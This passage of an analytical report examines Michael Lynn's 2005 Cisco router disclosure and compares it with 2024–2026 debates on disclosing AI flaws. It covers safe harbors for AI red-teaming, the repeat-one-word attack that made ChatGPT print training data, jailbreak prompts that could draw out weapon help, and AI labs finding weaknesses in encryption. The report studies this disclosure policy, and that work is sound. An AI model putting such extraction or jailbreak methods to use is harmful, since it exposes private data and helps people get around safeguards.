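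The objection about broken promises does not depend on whether anyone attacked a router afterwards. Lynn's best answer is that customers could not have learned what they needed any other way, but the joint talk that Cisco and ISS offered makes that uncertain. If the companies had said plainly there that an attacker could take over a router, and urged customers to upgrade, they would have delivered most of his message. But Lynn said his employer had ordered him to drop all mention of reverse engineering or lose his job. Without a demonstration, the audience would have had to take Cisco's word about its own software.

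### Did the talk get routers patched?

Moss wrote in November 2005 that operators had patched "thousands" of Cisco routers since the talk, and that without it those machines would still be unpatched. He gave no count or source. The number is easy to believe, given how many routers Cisco had sold. The claim that they would otherwise still be unpatched is too strong, because operators also upgrade for ordinary reasons, and Cisco had withdrawn many old versions of IOS that spring. Measuring the talk's effect would have required comparing how quickly operators upgraded before and after it.

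The best evidence on Moss's side is the July advisory, which the talk prompted and which at least some operators very likely acted on. Many still hesitated. After the November advisory, some wrote to the SANS Internet Storm Center to ask about rushing to upgrade, according to Bueno (2005), in *Cisco IOS Security Advisory*, and Moss admitted that many more routers needed patching. Lindner, the researcher known as FX, explained in 2009 that upgrading IOS tended to break something in the network, and that operators cared more about keeping the network running than about the security of individual routers.

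### The router worm and later attacks

Lynn did not predict an immediate worm. He said "there's a ticking clock but we still have plenty of time", and tied the danger to the unreleased version of IOS. Four years later the worm had not appeared. Lindner, whose company offered a free service for detecting compromised routers, found that attackers still relied mostly on badly configured equipment and simple flaws that did not require memory corruption. *Router Exploitation* (Lindner, 2009), his slides for that year's Black Hat conference, added insiders to the known causes of compromise. He also thought it unlikely that successful attacks had gone unnoticed, because IOS crashed so easily.

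The main obstacle for attackers was the number of IOS versions. Lindner calculated that an attacker who guessed where a particular piece of code sat in memory had a 0.000366 percent chance of being right. He got around this by using code from ROMMON, the small program that starts the router, which comes in far fewer versions (he knew of eight for one popular model line). But the attacker still had to know the hardware and have a copy of the right ROMMON. Fendley (2009) noted in *Cisco IOS Exploitation Technique and Defense In Depth* that the method worked only on 1700 and 2600 series routers.

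Lindner nevertheless expected attackers to solve these problems eventually, and argued that researchers had to publish attacks so that defenders could prepare. Two years later, other researchers announced that they had overcome the variety of versions. The abstract of their talk, *Killing the Myth of Cisco IOS Diversity* (Black Hat, 2011), describes two pieces of shellcode that ran on many Cisco models and all known versions of IOS. They thought large-scale attacks were now feasible.

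Attackers later took over Cisco routers. In 2015 the security company Mandiant reported that intruders had installed an altered copy of IOS on 14 routers in Ukraine, the Philippines, Mexico and India, probably after logging in with default or stolen passwords. In 2021 APT28, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, broke into IOS routers in Ukraine and elsewhere and planted malware on some of them. The group exploited an overflow in SNMP, a protocol for monitoring network equipment, that Cisco had patched in 2017.

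Neither attack was a worm, and neither has a known connection to Lynn's technique. The first did not need a software flaw. The second supports his more general warnings, because the attackers used an overflow to take control of a router, and operators had left that bug unpatched for four years.

This evidence doesn't settle whether Lynn should have kept quiet. Winkler wrote that if no massive attacks followed there was "no harm, no foul", and by that test Lynn did well, at least up to 2009. But there are two good explanations for why no worm appeared. The talk may have led Cisco and its customers to close the hole in time, or the attack may always have been too difficult to spread, in which case the talk prevented very little. Lindner's work makes the second plausible without ruling out the first. Nobody can observe what attackers would have found on their own if Lynn had given his talk on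 internet telephony instead.

### Cisco's disclosure policy since July 2026

Twenty-one years after the talk, Cisco changed how much it tells customers about flaws in its software. In a June 2026 blog post, the company said it did so because AI models were finding bugs faster than it could handle them with separate advisories, and because attackers were exploiting flaws almost as soon as vendors disclosed them. According to Axios' *Cisco revamps vulnerability disclosures for the AI era*, the company had used AI to scan 1.8 billion lines of its own code in eight weeks, a job that would previously have taken about eight years.

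Under the new policy, which took effect in July, Cisco plans to publish advisories on the first and third Wednesday of each month and to name the affected products a week ahead. It generally waits until a fix is available. How much it then reveals depends on the flaw:

| Kind of flaw | What Cisco publishes |
|---|---|
| Attackers are exploiting it, or customers must take special steps | A separate CVE number and details, outside the schedule if necessary |
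| Cisco found it internally and it shares a type of weakness with others | One "umbrella" CVE number for the group, with the severity score of the worst flaw in it |
| Low risk | Usually no separate advisory, and less detail |
| It is in third-party or open-source components | The same as before |

Some of the withheld detail may become public later. Help Net Security's *Cisco refines its risk-based vulnerability disclosure for the AI era* reports that Cisco may describe the changes it made to the software some time after the first release.

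Cisco applied the policy to IOS XR, its separate operating system for large routers, on 2 September. Cisco (2026) grouped the flaws it had found by type and reported no known attacks. The flaws were listed under seven umbrella numbers and affected every release of the software, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Cisco Nexus 9000 Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Remote Attackers Run Code* (2026). Cisco rated the whole advisory critical, so even a critical flaw can end up in a group. Two weeks later, in a firewall release, Cisco (2026) issued separate advisories, as promised, for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

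Cisco denied that it was "sweeping issues away". It argued that customers can no longer assess flaws one at a time and are safest if they install the current release. Critics have objected that defenders need the details to look for signs of an attack. AI CERTs, a training company, attributes that worry to unnamed researchers and adds that a fixed schedule invites attackers to race to exploit each release.

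The policy is more open than Cisco's conduct in April 2005, when Cisco gave customers a patch without a security advisory. Customers now learn that a release fixes security flaws, what types of flaw they are, and how severe the worst one is. But they rely more on Cisco's rating, and Cisco can misjudge a flaw, as Lynn says it did in January 2005. An outside researcher checking a similar judgment today would have less published detail to start from, while a capable attacker could still compare the old and new software to find out what Cisco had changed.

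## The case and the disclosure of dangerous AI findings, 2024 to 2026

Writers on AI seldom mention Lynn's case, also known as "Ciscogate". When they compare AI with software security, they usually draw on the wider history of companies threatening researchers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues cite *Research Threats*, an archive that had listed 75 such incidents by July 2026. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues that early barriers to security research eventually led to today's disclosure processes, and that AI researchers now face similar barriers. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage the testing that would reveal flaws.

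Few people cite Lynn, perhaps because the settlement left no ruling for lawyers to use. He is also an awkward example for anyone who wants to protect outside researchers, because he was an employee who had signed a confidentiality agreement.

The comparison below is therefore this report's own analysis. It sets Lynn's case beside flaws that outsiders find in AI products, dangers that employees learn about at work, and dangerous knowledge that researchers produce with AI.

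| | Lynn, 2005 | Outsiders | Employees | Cryptography, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a fix exist? | For the bug, but not the technique | Often only a partial one | Depends on the danger | Yes, but not for messages already intercepted |
| Who could apply it? | Router operators | Usually the AI company | The employer, sometimes under orders from a regulator | Everyone who runs encrypted systems |
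| What did the finder withhold? | The working exploit | Sometimes the exact prompts | Often the evidence | The methods and dates |
| Who could silence the finder? | Cisco and ISS, through a court | The AI company, by closing an account or suing | The employer, through contracts and pay | Possibly the US government |
| Would others find it? | Probably, in time | Often | Rarely | Very likely |

### What researchers gained after 2005

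Security researchers have more legal protection than they did in 2005. In 2021 the US Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law that had worried Granick. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to use that law against good-faith security research. Since 2016 an exemption in copyright law has let researchers break digital locks to look for flaws. Many companies also offer a safe harbor, a promise not to sue researchers who follow their disclosure rules. Britain has moved more slowly. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported in May that a planned reform of the country's computer misuse law would protect roughly 300 researchers.

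Most of this would have helped Lynn little. The FBI was apparently looking into trade secrets, which the 2022 policy does not cover. Cisco's copyright claim was about code on slides, not a digital lock. A safe harbor for outsiders would not have released Lynn from his contract with ISS. A 2016 federal law would have helped more, because under it reverse engineering is not an improper way to obtain a trade secret. But the law does not specify whether this still holds when someone breaks a software license.

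Company promises can also look doubtful when a researcher ignores the rules, as Microsoft's 2026 dispute with a researcher called Nightmare Eclipse showed. By late May the researcher had published exploit code for six unpatched flaws in Microsoft products. Microsoft (2026) called such releases "never justifiable" and said its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers "and those that enable their criminal activity". Critics took this as a threat to prosecute the researcher. Katie Moussouris, who pioneered Microsoft's bug bounty programs, said the statement would make researchers trust the company less, according to Notebookcheck. A few days later Microsoft said it would not take researchers to court for publishing their findings, according to a news item in iThome's *Nightmare-Eclipse*.

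Lynn was much more careful than Nightmare Eclipse. Cisco had patched his flaw three months before he spoke, and he withheld the exploit. Nightmare Eclipse gave attackers working code before customers had a patch, and attackers used three of the six flaws before Microsoft released patches, according to the security vendor Aviatrix. Lynn's argument that customers needed to know is weak in such a case, because customers can do little with the knowledge.

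The releases continued after the threat. Burnel (2026), in *Windows Zero-Days*, reported that in September the researcher identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, whom Microsoft had dismissed from its security response team. Arghire (2026), in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'*, reported that he published another Windows exploit in November.

### Outsiders who find flaws in AI products

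Naceri also complained that Microsoft had deleted the account he used to report bugs. Losing an account matters more to people who test AI. Lynn could study a router on his desk, and Cisco had no way to switch it off, but most people reach the leading AI models through the developer's own servers. The developer can therefore end a researcher's work by closing an account, without going to court.

In March 2024, more than 300 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect researchers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. The paper behind the letter, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, called for a legal safe harbor and a "technical" one, under which companies would not suspend accounts for good-faith research. Longpre and colleagues took the idea of a legal safe harbor from software security and considered the two protections together a minimum.

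A 2023 finding shows how AI flaws resemble the one Lynn disclosed and how they differ. Researchers, several of them at Google DeepMind, found that ChatGPT would sometimes print passages from its training data, including personal details, if a user asked it to repeat one word forever. They told OpenAI in August and published 90 days later. They warned that blocking this request would not fix the underlying problem, which was that the model had memorized the data. Kinsella had made the same point about patching the IPv6 bug.

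Cisco's customers had to install the April patch themselves, and Lynn wanted to give them a reason to do it, but OpenAI could block the request for every user at once, whether or not they had heard of the problem. Lynn's main defense therefore does not apply to AI products that run on the developer's servers. It applies better to models that people download and run themselves, although an attacker can keep the old version.

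There is still a good case for publishing. Users who cannot repair a model can decide what to trust it with, which is close to Schneier's argument for telling customers about flaws. Other developers' models may have the same weakness. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) makes this second point and proposes standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programs that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a center that would pass each report to every affected company.

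The case for restraint is strongest when a flaw lets people get dangerous help from a model. Turning Lynn's slides into an attack would have taken skill and much work, but anyone can copy a prompt. A prompt that makes one model explain how to build a weapon may also work on other companies' models, and perhaps none of those companies has a complete fix. Researchers can usually describe such a flaw and prove it to the developers without publishing the prompt, much as Lynn demonstrated his attack without releasing it.

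Companies and lawmakers have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the 2024 paper. Some companies pay for reports of prompts that defeat their safeguards, but OpenAI's 2025 program for biological risks required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement, which let the company learn of flaws without making them public. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on AI trustworthiness. It found that the obstacles to this research came mainly from the companies' control of accounts and their terms of service, which the exemption would not have changed.

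The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who follow certain rules. The companies may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing would materially increase the risk. The code is voluntary, and the promise applies only to the most capable models.

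Lynn spoke about 30 business days after he demonstrated his attack to Cisco in Atlanta. Under a rule like the European one, Cisco would have had to show why it needed the extra year. It could have cited the risk of a router worm, so the rule's exception might have mattered more than its deadline.

### Employees who know of a danger

Lynn was an employee, so in some ways he was more like staff at AI companies than like outside researchers. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between promising never to criticize the company and risking the loss of equity they had already earned. OpenAI said it would stop doing this and released former employees from the promise.

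On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to give up agreements that bar criticism of the company over risks, set up an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and independent experts, and let staff criticize them openly. They also asked companies not to punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They said whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them came from legal activity.

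Lynn had the same problem, because Cisco broke no obvious law by releasing a patch without an advisory. But the letter would not have helped him much. Under its principles, employees who criticize a company in public should still protect its trade secrets, and Cisco and ISS sued over trade secrets and confidentiality. A company that defines its secrets broadly could use that condition against the employees the letter was meant to protect.

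The best argument for letting employees speak is that nobody else may be able to. Lindner had attacked IOS from outside, so Lynn could say that others would find what he had found. But an outsider can hardly discover that a company skipped a safety test or ignored its result. If employees keep quiet, the danger may stay hidden until it causes harm. The fix may also depend on management, which is less likely to act if no one outside the company knows about the problem.

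The argument for restraint is that an employee may not know all the relevant facts, and that the evidence itself can be dangerous. A document showing that a model can help make a weapon may also explain how to do it. But outsiders cannot judge a warning that leaves out all such evidence. Readers of Lynn's remarks about the stolen IOS code had this problem in 2005.

Confidential reporting to a regulator avoids much of this problem, and recent laws encourage it. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks at companies developing frontier models. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, even if nobody has broken the law. The danger must involve a catastrophic risk, defined as one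 that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

California's law does not protect an employee who goes to the press or, like Lynn, gives a conference talk. The 2016 trade secrets law has a similar limit, since it protects people who report suspected crimes in confidence to officials or lawyers.

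European law is broader. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act. They protect people who go public if the authorities failed to act in time, or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. Lynn might not have qualified even under these rules, because he had not predicted an immediate worm.

### Dangerous knowledge produced with AI

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main code-breaking agency, urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. In its advisory, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the NSA said AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affected some of the encryption now in use. The New York Times reported the next day that the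 NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates. They saw no immediate threat to the public. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

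The statement did not mention a pause. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work at the NSA's request. They said Anthropic had been waiting since October and Google since November. VandeHei found it unclear whether all three had complied.

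#### A warning without the method

As with Lynn's bug, a fix exists but many people have not installed it. The post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. But they cannot protect messages that someone has already copied, and the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. Replacing encryption is also slow. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what is wrong, do not expect to finish converting their own systems until the first half of 2027.

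Lynn's argument that people need a reason to upgrade therefore applies better here than to most AI flaws. The government and the companies gave people a reason without revealing the method, and it had an effect within days. Google and Mozilla sped up their own moves to new encryption, according to Geo News. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. A bare warning from Lynn would have been less persuasive, because Cisco could have contradicted him. Cisco itself could have issued a credible warning in 2005 without a demonstration, but it chose not to.

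The best reason to withhold the methods is that defenders can mostly do without them. An administrator replaces an old encryption system in much the same way whatever its flaw, while an attacker needs to know how the attack works. But withholding the methods also prevents independent experts from checking the claims, and operators have to guess which systems are most urgent. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, two very widely used kinds of encryption. That advice is useful, but it covers an enormous number of systems.

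Anthropic did publish a different result on 30 November, about lattices, the mathematical structures behind much post-quantum encryption. The new attack would need quantum computers of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use, according to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Publishing that result while withholding the more dangerous ones seems sensible, but it requires the public to trust the companies and the government to judge the danger correctly.

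#### Pausing the research

Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but objected to slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She wrote this the day before the joint statement, which cites her. She has a commercial interest in the field, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument has good evidence behind it, since two companies found weaknesses separately within months. Lynn had much weaker evidence that others would soon find what he had found.

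The strongest argument for a pause is that nobody can steal results the labs have not yet produced. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could take the labs' work and use it to break encryption. A pause might also give operators more time to change their systems.

The pause may not give the world enough time to replace its encryption. One of Reuters' sources said that it had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, foreign labs could reach the same ability well before most of the world has switched. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The estimates describe a general gap, so a Chinese lab won't necessarily make these particular discoveries within 90 days. But a pause that applies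 only to American companies also delays the people most likely to warn everyone else.

The NSA's request is broader than the 2005 injunction. Cisco and ISS needed a court order and Lynn's agreement, and the order covered only Cisco's material and the research Lynn had done at ISS. Even if it barred him from working with Cisco code at all, as eWeek reported, he could still research other companies' products. The NSA asked the companies to stop a whole line of research, and no court has reviewed the request. According to Reuters, the agency is also considering a right to see important findings first, limits on what commercial users can do, and security clearances for people who do sensitive work. It is unclear whether any of this would be legally binding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when".

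Clearances would affect researchers as well as their employers. AI companies employ experts from many countries, and one of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.
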